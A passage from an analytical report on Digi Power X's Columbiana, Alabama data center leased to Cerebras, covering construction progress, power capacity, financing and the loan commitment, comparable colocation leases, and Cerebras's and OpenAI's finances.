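| Construction of the data center | About to start in May, "on target" in October |
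| Cooling, generators, fiber and testing | No separate milestones in the May or October announcements |

The finished items are important because a developer without a grid connection could not have considered a December date. But none of them is part of the data center itself. In May, Digi Power X still had to build nearly everything between the substation and Cerebras's computers.

### A new building, a refit or a set of modules

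Accounts differ on whether Digi Power X is building a new facility or converting an existing one. Baxtel's directory lists the company's "purpose-built" campus as a retrofit with ARMS 200 modules, but the same entry also labels it "New facility under construction". Data Center Map, another directory, describes the February 2025 plan as a conversion of the existing site into a 55 MW colocation facility.

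The ARMS 200 part of Baxtel's description is probably out of date. In November 2025, before Cerebras signed, Amar planned to fill Columbiana with ARMS 200 modules, up to 40 MW of IT load. By October 2026, Digi Power X (2026) was describing the 40 MW campus, still under construction, separately from a single ARMS 200 module that had been supporting its GPU rental business since May. It said it would use more modules to expand that business and did not mention them in connection with Cerebras.

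It is less clear whether Cerebras's computers will sit inside the old foundry buildings. The buildings are large enough, since 40 MW spread over their 160,000 square feet is only 250 watts per square foot, low for AI hardware. But Digi Power X also had room for a new building, because it had enlarged the Alabama property to more than 50 acres, according to Rallies' *Digi Power X Shifts to AI Infrastructure, Boosts Cash to $78.5M*, an automated news summary. "Purpose-built" could describe either a new structure or a new data center inside an old shell.

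Cerebras's space will most likely be a new data center on the old foundry property, possibly reusing some of its buildings, with the ARMS 200 module operating separately nearby. Amar said in 2025 that Digi Power X could deliver an ARMS system within 180 days. That claim and the first module's performance would be direct evidence about Phase 1's schedule if Cerebras's space were made of modules, but they are much weaker evidence for a conventional build.

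Digi Power X also no longer fully controls US Data Centers, the company that develops the modules. Amar called it wholly owned in November 2025, but by October 2026 Digi Power X described itself only as the largest shareholder.

### The power budget

On the November 2025 call, Amar said the company would deploy 55 MW by the fourth quarter of 2026, "which is 40 MW critical IT load". The 55 MW is therefore power from the grid, and the other 15 MW is for cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of total power to IT load, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is 55 divided by 40, or 1.375.

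New liquid-cooled data centers often average a power usage effectiveness (total power divided by computing power) of 1.1 to 1.3 over a year. The grid connection has to be large enough for the hottest Alabama summer afternoon, when cooling uses the most power, so 1.375 is a cautious planning figure and doesn't imply bad design.

The table shows how much power would remain for the company's own GPUs after Cerebras takes 40 MW of IT load, if the GPUs need the same proportion of overhead as the Cerebras load. The last column uses a later figure of 70 MW for the site.

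| Peak PUE | Grid power for Cerebras | IT load left from 55 MW | IT load left from 70 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 44 MW | 10 MW | 23.6 MW |
| 1.2 | 48 MW | 5.8 MW | 18.3 MW |
| 1.25 | 50 MW | 4 MW | 16 MW |
| 1.3 | 52 MW | 2.3 MW | 13.8 MW |
| 1.375 | 55 MW | 0 | 10.9 MW |

At the company's own ratio, Cerebras needs all 55 MW. Amar originally expected colocation to take 75% to 80% of the 40 MW, leaving 8 to 10 MW for GPUs, but Cerebras took all 40 MW. Any GPUs at Columbiana now have to run on power saved through more efficient cooling or on extra power from the utility.

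Extra power may be available. Rallies reported that the Alabama site had 70 MW approved by the end of 2025, which would leave almost 11 MW of IT load for other uses even at a PUE of 1.375. The 70 MW figure may be unreliable, since it comes from an automated summary and Amar was still quoting 55 MW in mid-November 2025. Delivering the approved power may also require more transformers or stronger lines.

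The GPU business needs very little power for now. Its first module uses slightly under 1 MW. Rallies' *Digi Power X Invests $35M in NVIDIA Vera Rubin* reports that in June the company committed $35 million to Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPU systems, for deployment in early 2027. The company's earlier GPU spending implies $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, so the new systems would add only 0.7 to 1.4 MW, and they might go to another site. The company's GPUs are therefore unlikely to leave Cerebras short of power, but a second large colocation tenant would be much harder to fit in at Columbiana.

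Phase 2 is harder to supply with power than Phase 1. At the same ratio, Phase 1 needs about 21 MW from the grid, slightly less than the 22 MW the site already had as a bitcoin mine in late 2024. Phase 2 needs about 34 MW more. In May, Digi Power X described the finished substation as "serving phase 1", so it is unclear whether it can also supply Phase 2. If Phase 2 needs another large transformer, the company would have had to order it well before signing with Cerebras to stay on schedule, because waits of two years or more have been common recently.

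The February 2025 plan had phases of 22 MW and 33 MW, which add up to the same 55 MW. If those figures were grid power, they convert to 16 MW and 24 MW of IT load, almost the same as the 15 MW and 25 MW in the Cerebras agreement. Most of the apparent cut to the first phase, from 22 MW to 15 MW, would then be a change of units. The old cost estimate of $8 million per megawatt would also become about $11 million per megawatt of IT load.

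### Alabama Power and local approvals

Alabama Power is a regulated utility, and Digi Power X cannot simply switch to another supplier if the power comes late. The utility has to bring enough capacity to the edge of the site, while Digi Power X pays for and runs the equipment on the site. The finalized connection and the power agreement remove most of the risk of late power for Phase 1, but they do so for Phase 2 only if they already cover the full 55 MW.

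Local approval should be easier here than on farmland because the property has already been used for heavy industry, as a foundry for decades and then as a bitcoin mine. Digi Power X cited a "favourable regulatory environment" when it announced the deal, but did not list the permits it held. A project like this normally needs building permits and electrical and fire inspections, and a final inspection can delay the opening even when the equipment works. Backup generators may also need an air permit, which the Alabama Department of Environmental Management issues in Shelby County. Any land the company added to the foundry property could be zoned differently.

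Neither the May announcement nor the October update mentions a dispute with neighbors, though companies rarely disclose such disputes in press releases. Objections to data centers usually concern noise, water and electricity prices. At Columbiana, noise is the easiest of these to compare with the bitcoin mine the company ran there until 2025. Bitcoin mines are loud because thousands of small fans cool the machines. Liquid cooling removes many of those fans, but the outdoor cooling equipment will still run day and night, and the company will have to test the generators regularly.

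Water use depends on the cooling design. In October, the company said its planned AI sites in New York would be quieter and would recirculate their coolant without routine evaporation. It made neither promise for Columbiana in that update. The Cerebras facility may well use a similar closed loop inside the building, but it could still evaporate water outside to get rid of the heat.

### Progress reports since May

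Digi Power X has not changed either completion date since it announced the deal.

| Date in 2026 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Reported progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 5 | December | First quarter of 2027 | Substation and grid connection complete, construction about to start |
| June 3 | December 15 | End of March 2027 | Long-lead equipment secured |
| July 7 | On track | On track | About $95 million spent at Columbiana |
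| August 14 | December | March 2027 | Long-lead equipment for both phases on site or on its way |
| October 13 | December | March 2027 | Construction "on target" |
| November 13 | December 15 | End of March 2027 | First bills to Cerebras expected in January |

For the July entry, Baystreet.ca's *Digi Power X Dipped on Operations Update* quoted the company as saying that the buildout was on track, and Digi Power X (2026) gave a spending figure the same day. The spending figure is better evidence than the company's statement because it shows that the company was buying equipment and paying builders on a large scale within two months of signing.

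The August report is the most encouraging of the six. According to Simply Wall St, management said some of the equipment was arriving ahead of schedule. Long-lead equipment usually means transformers, switchgear, generators and large cooling units, and late delivery of any of these is one of the most common reasons data centers open late. If everything for Phase 1 had arrived by early autumn, the remaining risks were mostly in installation and testing, where a builder can recover some lost time by adding workers and shifts.

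The later reports give less detail about the building itself. By mid-November, with a month to go, a project on schedule should have had its main equipment installed and testing under way. Reporting either milestone would have been more useful than repeating that the date was unchanged. The expected January bills do suggest that management still believed in the date, as does the July update's 2027 revenue forecast, which was based on a full year of Phase 1 operations (Digi Power X, 2026).

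As of December 6, nine days before the deadline, the November results were the latest news on Phase 1. The lack of newer updates is only weak evidence of a problem, because a company on track to finish on December 15 would have little reason to announce anything earlier, and one that expected to be two or three weeks late might wait to see whether it could catch up.

### The first module and the record on earlier deadlines

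The only AI capacity that Digi Power X has completed at Columbiana is the ARMS 200 module, which supplies slightly under 1 MW for SubQ AI. It started later than planned. On November 14, 2025, Amar said the module would be on by the end of December and tested in the first week of January. By early 2026, the company expected to finish testing in April. The module went live on May 15, about four and a half months after the date Amar had given.

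A delay of that length is not unusual for the first module of a new design. Digi Power X was working with the server maker Supermicro to install the computers as well as the power and cooling, whereas for Cerebras it only has to supply the space. But management was confident about a date a few weeks away and still missed it by months, so its confidence in November 2026 is less reassuring.

The company says the module has worked since then and operates at Tier III standards. On the 2025 call, Amar described the design as "rated three", which resembles the ratings in TIA-942, another data center standard, rather than the Uptime Institute's tiers. The two standards have similar aims, but a rating under one is not a certificate under the other. By the end of June, the module had earned revenue from roughly five weeks of GPU use, so its power, cooling and network connection were evidently good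 enough for a paying customer. Phase 1, however, is more than 15 times as large and has to cool very different hardware.

Digi Power X missed its larger targets by much more:

| Promised | Target for AI capacity | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 5 MW by late 2025 or early 2026, then growth to 20 MW | Slightly under 1 MW in May 2026 |
| November 2025 | 5 MW in the first quarter of 2026 | None until May 15 |
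| November 2025 | 15 MW in the second quarter | Slightly under 1 MW |
| November 2025 | An additional 30 MW in the third quarter | Still one module in mid-October |

Amar's three quarterly figures add up to 50 MW, although he gave the total as 55 MW, and they probably refer to grid power. The shortfall is large however the figures are interpreted. He also forecast about $65 million of AI revenue for 2026, with $50 million from colocation and $15 million from GPUs. Digi Power X's quarterly results show only about $6.7 million of AI revenue through the end of September, when the AI colocation space was still under construction.

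The earlier targets are better evidence of management announcing optimistic dates before it has the customers and money to meet them than of slow construction. In November 2025 Digi Power X was still negotiating with possible colocation tenants, and developers seldom spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a data center before they have a tenant. Once Cerebras signed, the company replaced the old timetable with a new one and started spending heavily.

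Phase 1 has a customer and, according to the company, the equipment and power it needs to open in December, but the schedule is tight for a first project of this size. It could plausibly open on time, though an opening in January or February would not be surprising given the late first module and the amount of testing required. A delay of a few weeks would do little damage to a ten-year contract unless it triggered a penalty or pushed back Phase 2.

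Phase 2 looks less likely to meet its March date. It is two thirds larger than Phase 1, needs most of the site's new power, and is due only fifteen weeks later. Builders can work on both phases at once, and the company said the long-lead equipment for Phase 2 was also on site or on its way by August. But the same small team has to finish testing Phase 1 while it completes Phase 2, and as of early December there was no report that the loan meant to help pay for the work had closed.

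## How the construction is paid for

Digi Power X has paid for the Columbiana campus almost entirely by selling new shares. It had no long-term debt when it signed the Cerebras agreement. By October 13, when it announced a $200 million loan commitment, it had spent about $153 million on buildings and equipment in 2026.

### Cash and spending in 2026

Digi Power X had $1.7 million in cash in June 2025. The 2026 figures come from its first-quarter results (Digi Power X, 2026), The Motley Fool's *Digi Power X (DGXX) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and the October loan announcement.

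| Date in 2026 | Cash | Capital spending since January 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 31 | $73 million | Not given |
| May 15 | About $125 million | About $45 million |
| June 30 | $142.4 million | Not given |
| August 14 | About $150 million | About $110 million |
| October 13 | About $135 million | About $153 million |

The spending covers all of Digi Power X, including about $30 million of GPUs that Cerebras will not use. Without those GPUs, the campus had cost about $123 million by mid-October. The true figure could be higher if the company bought some of the GPUs before January, or lower if it had already paid deposits on the $35 million of Vera Rubin systems it ordered in June.

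Digi Power X's cash fell by only about $7 million from the end of June to October 13. Capital spending over roughly the same period was about $58 million, estimated from the $95 million spent on Columbiana by July 7. The fall in cash leaves about $50 million of that spending unexplained, and the company says it sold no shares through its at-the-market program in the third quarter.

The $12 million contribution from a tenant explains part of the gap. Another part may be outside investment in the module developer US Data Centers, whose share sales cut Digi Power X's stake from 55% in May to 48% in August. At the $125 million valuation Michel Amar quoted on the August call, a sale of that size would have raised $16 million to $18 million. Some of the rest may be unpaid bills that the company had counted as spending, in which case it already owed part of the $135 million.

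The company spent about $21 million a month between mid-August and mid-October, but its most expensive months probably came after October. Amar said in August that the Phase 2 equipment with the longest lead times would arrive in November and December, and suppliers of transformers and generators usually take a deposit with the order and collect much of the balance around delivery.

### How much came from new shares

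Digi Power X had $279.6 million in total assets and $265.0 million in shareholders' equity (assets minus liabilities) at the end of June, according to Quartr. It therefore owed about $15 million, and its owners had financed 95% of its assets.

The same figures give a rough total for the money raised. A year earlier the company had $37 million in assets, so its equity was no more than that. Equity then grew by at least $228 million in a year when the company lost about $36 million, so owners put in at least $264 million. Besides cash from share sales, this total includes shares given to staff as pay, the value of exercised warrants, and possibly the outside investment in US Data Centers.

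The share count rose just as sharply. Dividing the company's losses by its losses per share gives an average of about 37 million shares in the second quarter of 2025 and 84 million a year later. The count reached 102 million in October.

The share count may have risen again since then. The company's Canadian share price and market value on November 21 imply about 113 million shares, but this is weak evidence of new sales because data providers count shares in different ways. The figure is worth checking against the company's next filing, since the October statement about the at-the-market program covered only the months through September.

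On the August call, Amar described the program as "a necessary evil". He said that a company with less than $2 million in the bank could not have borrowed from anyone, so it had to sell shares first to raise the cash lenders wanted it to have. This defense is reasonable, because lenders to a construction project normally expect the owner to put in a large share of the cost, and Digi Power X had no other obvious way to raise it.

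Amar also said that, as far as he remembered, the company had sold no shares through the program below about $7.25, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts. The share count rose by about 32.5 million between the May announcement and October. Selling that many shares at $7.25 would have raised $236 million. But cash rose by only $69 million in the second quarter, and even if all $95 million of the spending at Columbiana through early July fell in that quarter, the company would have needed to raise only about $165 million, or $5 per new share. Some of the new shares probably came from warrants and staff awards, and the 69.5 million count quoted in May may already have been out of date. Even so, many of the new shares must have brought in much less than $7.25.

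Still, the company sold its new shares at a good time. Raising $165 million at November's price of $1.85 would have taken about 89 million shares, nearly three times as many as it sold in May. Those who bought the new shares have lost most of their money, but earlier shareholders are better off than if the company had waited.

Digi Power X can sell many more shares. In April it filed a shelf registration for up to $750 million of securities, according to Quartr's *Digi Power X (DGX) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. A shelf registration lets a company complete most of the paperwork in advance and then sell securities in portions when it wants money. The $750 million is a maximum, not necessarily the amount the company intends to raise. At $1.85 a share, the company's market value was about $210 million, so raising anything close to the full amount by selling shares would leave new shareholders owning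 most of the company. Even the $175 million at-the-market program would require about 95 million new shares at that price.

Staff awards add a little more dilution. In May the company granted 650,000 stock options and 1.73 million restricted share units, which turn into shares over three years. Together they equal about 3.4% of the shares quoted at the time. The options are worth little for now because they let the holder buy shares at C$9.84, more than three times the November price.

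### The $200 million loan commitment

Digi Power X said in May that it was in "active discussions" about borrowing, and in August that the talks were advanced. In October it announced a commitment letter for $200 million from an unnamed "major lending institution." The loan would roughly equal the company's market value in late November.

Goldman Sachs is syndicating the loan, which means finding lenders to share it. The unnamed institution made the commitment, and the announcement doesn't indicate that Goldman is lending its own money. Goldman's involvement is mildly encouraging, since a large bank risks some damage to its reputation if a deal it is marketing collapses.

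The borrower would be a project company, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. Digi Power X would normally transfer the campus and the Cerebras agreement to this company, which would collect the rent, pay the running costs and the lender, and pass the rest to Digi Power X. Lenders often hold back this remaining cash until the project has built up a reserve or passed certain financial tests, so Digi Power X may have to wait for some of it even after Cerebras starts paying rent.

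A half-built data center earns nothing, so the lender also wants a claim on the parent company, Digi Power X, which would guarantee the loan until the project is complete. If the campus ran over budget or the builder failed to finish, the lender could demand payment from Digi Power X. The guarantee is unsecured, so the lender could not seize particular assets of the parent, such as its New York power plant, ahead of other creditors. It would have to rely on whatever the company had, which in October included $135 million in cash, less than the loan.

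After completion, the guarantee would cover only "other limited matters", which in most project loans means things like fraud or misuse of the project's money. If Cerebras stopped paying in 2030, for example, the lender could take over the campus but generally could not pursue Digi Power X's other businesses for the balance. Shareholders would lose their investment in Columbiana but keep the rest of the company. When this protection begins depends on the definition of completion, which the company has not disclosed. If completion requires both phases, a delay in Phase 2 would keep the parent company liable for longer.

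The October announcement gave 90 days to close the loan, a period that ends on January 11, 2027. As of December 6, there was no report that the loan had closed. The announcement did not give an interest rate, repayment date or repayment schedule, so the cost of the loan is unknown.

The commitment is also weaker than the word suggests, because it is subject to final contracts and to the lender completing its due diligence. Borrowers usually try to have a lender finish these checks before it signs a commitment letter, since otherwise it can still find a reason to withdraw. Here the lender would presumably examine the construction schedule, the Cerebras agreement and Cerebras's finances. Any of these could lead it to change the terms, and it might wait to see whether Phase 1 opens before it lends.

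The loan was probably always going to be more useful for Phase 2, because its window closes four weeks after Phase 1 is due and the company had said in May that it would pay for Phase 1 itself. In August, Amar said that the loan would also let the company "get cash back" for money it had already spent. The October announcement was less explicit, describing the loan as supporting completion and "related project costs".

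### What the campus is likely to cost

The $200 million loan equals $5 million per megawatt of IT load. Lenders rarely finance the full cost of a building, so the total budget is probably larger, and the loan allows only a rough estimate of it. If the loan covered 70% of the cost, a plausible share for a project with a signed tenant, the campus would cost about $286 million, or $7.1 million per megawatt.

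The closest thing to a published budget is the February 2025 estimate of $440 million for the site. By that estimate, Cerebras's 40 MW would cost the full $440 million if the estimate's megawatts were grid power, as seems likely, or $320 million if they were IT load.

The table applies these three totals to the company's position in October. It assumes the campus had cost $123 million by then. It leaves out any earlier spending and the company's other plans.

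| Total cost | Loan's share of cost | Left to pay in October | Shortfall without the loan | Cash left with the loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $286 million | 70% | $163 million | $28 million | $172 million |
| $320 million | 63% | $197 million | $62 million | $138 million |
| $440 million | 45% | $317 million | $182 million | $18 million |

The company could afford Phase 1 in every case. Even at $11 million per megawatt, Phase 1 would cost $165 million, while the company's cash on hand and the money it had already spent totaled $258 million. Amar's August claim that the company had enough to "self-fund most of the data center" was also accurate at all three totals, though only barely at the highest.

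Without the loan, the company would have to find between $28 million and $182 million elsewhere for Phase 2, depending on the cost of construction. Raising that by selling shares at $1.85 would take between about 15 million and 98 million new shares. Issuing 15 million would be a minor problem for shareholders, but issuing 98 million would nearly double the share count.

Another option is convertible notes, a kind of debt that the holder can exchange for shares. WhiteFiber, a data center company that came out of the bitcoin miner Bit Digital, sold $310 million of them in August 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *WhiteFiber closes $310 million note sale* that only about $180 million was left for other purposes after fees and a payment to restructure earlier debt. A separate loan for its North Carolina data center had not yet closed. WhiteFiber's experience suggests that project loans for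 small landlords can take a long time to close even when investors are willing to buy other kinds of debt.

Digi Power X has other uses for its cash. Besides the Vera Rubin order, it has bought an office and laboratory in Silicon Valley, and Amar wants to convert 40 to 50 MW of its New York capacity to colocation in 2027. The $350 million plan for new capacity that year would cost more than the company would have left in any row of the table. Amar expects to finance the GPUs separately, because banks and investment firms have begun to set resale values for them and can now lend against them. That would help, but the company would have to repay the loan, and the chips lose value quickly.

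### What the rent leaves after costs and loan payments

Once both phases are open, Cerebras will pay about $107 million a year on average. How much of that reaches Digi Power X depends on figures that the company has not disclosed, so the following calculation uses assumptions for everything except the rent and the size of the loan:

- Staff, maintenance, insurance and property tax cost 15% of the rent.
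- Electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and either Cerebras or Digi Power X pays for it.
- The loan carries 10% interest, and the project company repays it in equal yearly payments over ten years.

| Per year, both phases open | Cerebras pays for electricity | Digi Power X pays for electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | $107 million | $107 million |
| Operating costs | $16 million | $16 million |
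| Electricity | None | $26 million |
| Left before loan payments | $91 million | $65 million |
| Loan payments | $33 million | $33 million |
| Left for Digi Power X | $58 million | $32 million |

These amounts are before tax and head office costs, and they are large for a company of this size. If the campus costs $320 million and the loan pays for $200 million of it, shareholders will have put in $120 million. They would get it back in about two years in the better case and just under four in the worse one, in which Digi Power X pays for power. Either would make the agreement a very good investment. If the campus costs $440 million, shareholders will have put in $240 million and would get it back in about four years in the better case. In the worse case it would take about seven and a half years, most of the agreement's ten-year term.

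The interest rate has much less influence. Loan payments would be about $28 million a year at 7% and about $37 million at 13%, a difference smaller than the electricity bill.

Late completion is a greater danger to the loan than a high interest rate. With only Phase 1 open, rent would be about $40 million a year. If Cerebras paid for electricity, about $34 million would remain after operating costs, barely enough for the loan payments. If Digi Power X paid for it, about $24 million would remain, enough to cover the interest but not the full loan payments. Presumably, the lender wants the parent's guarantee until the project is complete because of this risk.

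Many construction loans run for only a few years, and the borrower then replaces them with longer-term debt. If this loan works that way, Digi Power X would have lower payments at first but would need a new lender around the end of the decade. The new loan's terms would depend on Cerebras's finances at that point.

### How other landlords' leases and loans compare

Rent per megawatt per year is more useful for comparing leases than total contract value. Bitdeer, another bitcoin miner, has signed a colocation lease in Tydal, Norway, worth $4.7 billion, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Bitdeer Technologies Group Earnings Call*. That is more than four times the value of the Columbiana contract, but a larger site or a longer term could account for all of the difference.

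Four leases signed in 2025 provide a comparison. Cipher leased 168 MW in Texas to Fluidstack, a cloud company, for about $3 billion over ten years. Applied Digital leased 250 MW in North Dakota to CoreWeave, a much larger cloud company, for about $7 billion over 15 years. Hut 8 leased 245 MW at River Bend, Louisiana, to Fluidstack for $7 billion, also over 15 years. WhiteFiber's lease is the most similar to the Columbiana agreement because it covers 40 MW for ten years. WhiteFiber leased that capacity to Nscale, a young British cloud company, for about $865 million.

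| Landlord | Tenant | Rent per MW per year | Project debt per MW | Project debt in years of rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digi Power X | Cerebras | $2.68 million | $5 million, not closed | 1.9 |
| WhiteFiber | Nscale | $2.16 million | Loan not closed in August 2026 | – |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | $1.90 million | $13.3 million | 7.0 |
| Applied Digital | CoreWeave | $1.87 million | $9.4 million | 5.0 |
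| Cipher | Fluidstack | $1.79 million | $8.3 million | 4.7 |

Core Scientific's third-quarter results suggest a similar rent, about $1.78 million per megawatt a year, based on figures in Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Hits $215M* (2026). This is probably a slight underestimate.

Digi Power X is charging about 24% more than WhiteFiber and 50% more than Cipher. Part of the premium is probably due to the site's small size. A 40 MW site spreads its fixed costs over fewer megawatts, and WhiteFiber also charges more than the bigger landlords. Cerebras may also have paid extra for speed, because it signed in May for space in December.

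The other likely explanation is electricity. If Digi Power X has to pay for power out of the rent, its rent excluding electricity is only about $2 million per megawatt, which is between Hut 8's figure and WhiteFiber's, which also excludes electricity. The comparison does not show who pays for electricity at Columbiana, but it makes the less profitable column of the earlier table more plausible.

A total cost of $7.1 million per megawatt looks too low for Columbiana. Cipher, Applied Digital and Hut 8 each borrowed more than $8 million per megawatt, and their buildings must have cost more than that, since debt seldom covers the whole cost. The total looks low even allowing for the borrowed money that pays fees and interest during construction, and for what Digi Power X saved by already owning the land and a substation. The $440 million estimate is closer to what other landlords are paying,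 and at that cost the loan would cover less than half.

Those landlords could borrow more, largely because of who backed the rent. Fluidstack is a startup, but Google agreed to cover up to $1.4 billion of its obligations to Cipher and to back its rent at River Bend. Cipher then borrowed $1.4 billion at 7.125%. Applied Digital, which had no such guarantor and whose tenant, CoreWeave, was rated below investment grade, paid 9.25% on $2.35 billion. Cipher and Applied Digital differ in other ways, but the gap of about two percentage points gives some idea of what Google's support was worth. A rate two points lower would save about $4 million a year on a $200 million loan.

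Hut 8 got the best terms of the group. Its *Power-first execution model compounds* reports that the company raised $3.25 billion for River Bend and $4.25 billion for its Beacon Point campus, both with investment-grade ratings. The lenders have no claim on the parent company, and the projects repay the whole debt over its life, so Hut 8 will not need to refinance at maturity. Digi Power X would have to guarantee its much smaller loan until the campus is finished.

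No outside company has announced a guarantee of Cerebras's rent, although the redacted parts of the contract could contain one. Digi Power X's lender is therefore relying on Cerebras's credit and on Digi Power X itself, which has not yet opened a large site. The loan equals less than two years of rent, while Cipher, Applied Digital and Hut 8 borrowed about five to seven years' worth.

The loan's small size more likely reflects how much the lender was willing to risk on this landlord and this tenant than how much Digi Power X wanted to borrow. Amar has said repeatedly that he wants to recover cash and avoid selling more shares, and a company with those aims would normally borrow more if it could get good terms. Digi Power X may still have asked for less because its shareholders had already paid for so much of the work. A small loan also lets the project survive a fair amount of trouble without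 defaulting, since payments in the example above would take up only about a third to a half of the income left after running costs.

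## Whether Cerebras will need and pay for the space for ten years

Cerebras went public only in May 2026 and still loses money. It has enough cash to pay the Columbiana rent for years, but it may not be able to afford all the other space it has contracted for, and it may no longer want this site in the 2030s.

### Cerebras's finances since its listing

Cerebras listed its shares at $185, and they traded as high as $386.34 on May 14. On December 4 they closed at $105.36, 43% below the listing price (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*).

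The listing left Cerebras with a lot of cash. In April, Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) put the likely proceeds at about $2 billion. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) gives the company's cash at the end of June as $6.74 million. The figure is almost certainly meant to be $6.74 billion, because Cerebras had also raised $2 billion from private investors between September 2025 and January 2026.

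Cerebras (2026) listed that private funding in April, when it announced a five-year credit facility of up to $850 million. The facility is partly meant to fund more data center capacity. It works like an overdraft, so the $850 million is a borrowing limit rather than a debt.

Ten years of rent at Columbiana comes to about $1.07 billion, roughly 16% of the cash Cerebras had in June. Cerebras could pay this one landlord for a long time even if its business went badly. But it also has to build computers and pay for many other sites, and *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it was considering new financing in November.

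Cerebras's revenue is growing quickly. Its preferred measure, "core" revenue, rose from $191.3 million in the first quarter to $209.9 million in the second and $230.9 million in the third. Core revenue excludes some costs that Cerebras passes on to customers and ignores the accounting effect of warrants it gives to large customers. These warrants work like a discount given in shares. Under standard accounting rules, second-quarter revenue was only $180.1 million.

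The third-quarter operating loss was 14% of core revenue, or about $32 million, which was better than the company had forecast. Wheatley wrote that Cerebras had never shown a profit, but Bloomberg reported net income of $87.9 million for 2025, on revenue of $510 million. That profit is weak evidence about the underlying business, because net income improved by $573 million from 2024 while revenue grew by only $220 million. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than sales.

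### OpenAI and the other customers

Cerebras's largest contract is with OpenAI, which has committed to buy 750 MW of inference capacity through 2028. MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) values the agreement at more than $20 billion.

OpenAI supplied 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, or about $79 million if the percentage refers to core revenue. That share understates how much Cerebras depends on OpenAI. At the end of September, Cerebras had a backlog (contracted revenue it has not yet earned) of $26 billion. Cerebras can have earned very little of OpenAI's $20 billion commitment by then, so OpenAI must account for at least about three quarters of the backlog.

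G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, according to the prospectus Cerebras filed that year in its first attempt to go public. Cerebras has since found other customers, but the largest of them now accounts for most of its expected future revenue.

OpenAI's payments probably continue after 2028. Analysts expect Cerebras's total revenue to be about $3 billion in 2027, so most of the $20 billion has to come in 2028 or later, and it is unlikely to all come in one year. The 2028 date is more likely a deadline for providing the capacity, which OpenAI would then pay to use for some years. Even so, the OpenAI contract would probably end well before the Columbiana term does in 2037.

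How firmly OpenAI is bound to its order matters more to Digi Power X than the order's size. If OpenAI runs short of money, it could ask to postpone deliveries long before it defaults, and Cerebras could not easily refuse because OpenAI makes up most of its backlog.

Investors began to worry about this in early December. The Wall Street Journal reported on December 3 that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter revenue target. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as in September. Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% the next day.

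OpenAI has promised to spend far more than it earns. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030 and its cash at a little over $130 billion, and forecasts that it will use up about $45 billion in cash in 2026. OpenAI will need rapid growth or a lot of new money to meet those commitments, and it has already postponed its stock market listing to 2027.

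The Cerebras contract is less than 3% of the $750 billion, so OpenAI could cut its spending sharply and still keep the contract. Whether it would do so depends on how useful it finds Cerebras's machines. The signs so far are good. Cerebras (2026) said in August that it was a launch partner for GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, which suggests that OpenAI uses the machines for important products as well as experiments.

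Other AI developers have also found that customers will pay for speed. In May, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, looked at a faster version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The standard version produced about 40 tokens (small pieces of text) per second. The fast version had produced more than 100 before slowing to about 70, but SemiAnalysis believed it was still Anthropic's most profitable product. This is good evidence of demand for fast answers, but weaker evidence of demand for Cerebras, because other chip makers are pursuing the same customers. Amazon, for example, announced a competing inference chip, Trainium3SR, on December 1.

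Cerebras signed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Microsoft as customers in 2026. Wheatley noted concerns that these deals are small, since the backlog grew by only about $1 billion between August and the end of September. But that figure may not include the Microsoft deal, because Cerebras signed it around mid-October.

New customers do not always increase Cerebras's need for space. Under the AWS agreement, for example, the machines go into AWS's own data centers. Demand for the Columbiana space comes mainly from Cerebras's cloud business, in which Cerebras keeps the computers and has to house them. That business is growing fastest, with core cloud revenue in the second quarter almost four times what it was a year earlier.

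### Columbiana among Cerebras's other sites

By August, Cerebras had 600 MW of data center capacity under contract. Columbiana's 40 MW is about 7% of that, assuming the total includes it. The Bell Canada facility in Saskatchewan is 300 MW, more than seven times the size of Columbiana, though other tenants may take part of it. Cerebras is also building its own sites, and it has plans in Manitoba.

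The 600 MW is less than the 750 MW that OpenAI alone has ordered. Unless OpenAI or a partner houses some of the machines, Cerebras needs at least another 150 MW by the end of 2028, and more for its other customers. If OpenAI keeps to its order, Cerebras is therefore very unlikely to have spare space in the first two years of the Columbiana agreement.

The same figures show how much Cerebras has taken on. If it pays between $1.79 million per megawatt a year, as Fluidstack pays Cipher in Texas, and the $2.68 million it will pay at Columbiana, then 600 MW would cost:

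| | At Cipher's rent | At Columbiana's rent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent per year | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Rent over ten years | $10.7 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Columbiana's share of the ten-year total | 10% | 7% |
| Yearly rent as a share of expected 2026 revenue ($950 million) | 113% | 169% |
| Yearly rent as a share of expected 2027 revenue ($3 billion) | 36% | 54% |

This estimate is rough because some of the 600 MW may be in buildings Cerebras owns, terms vary, and much of the capacity will not open until after 2027. But it shows that Cerebras cannot pay for its planned sites from its current revenue. It needs the growth management forecasts, most of which depends on OpenAI.

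If Cerebras had to shrink, Columbiana would be an obvious place to save money because it is small and its rent is high. But the site should already be running and serving customers by then, and Cerebras would probably try first to delay or cancel sites that had not opened. This gives Digi Power X another reason to finish Phase 2 promptly.

### Why Cerebras chose a small landlord

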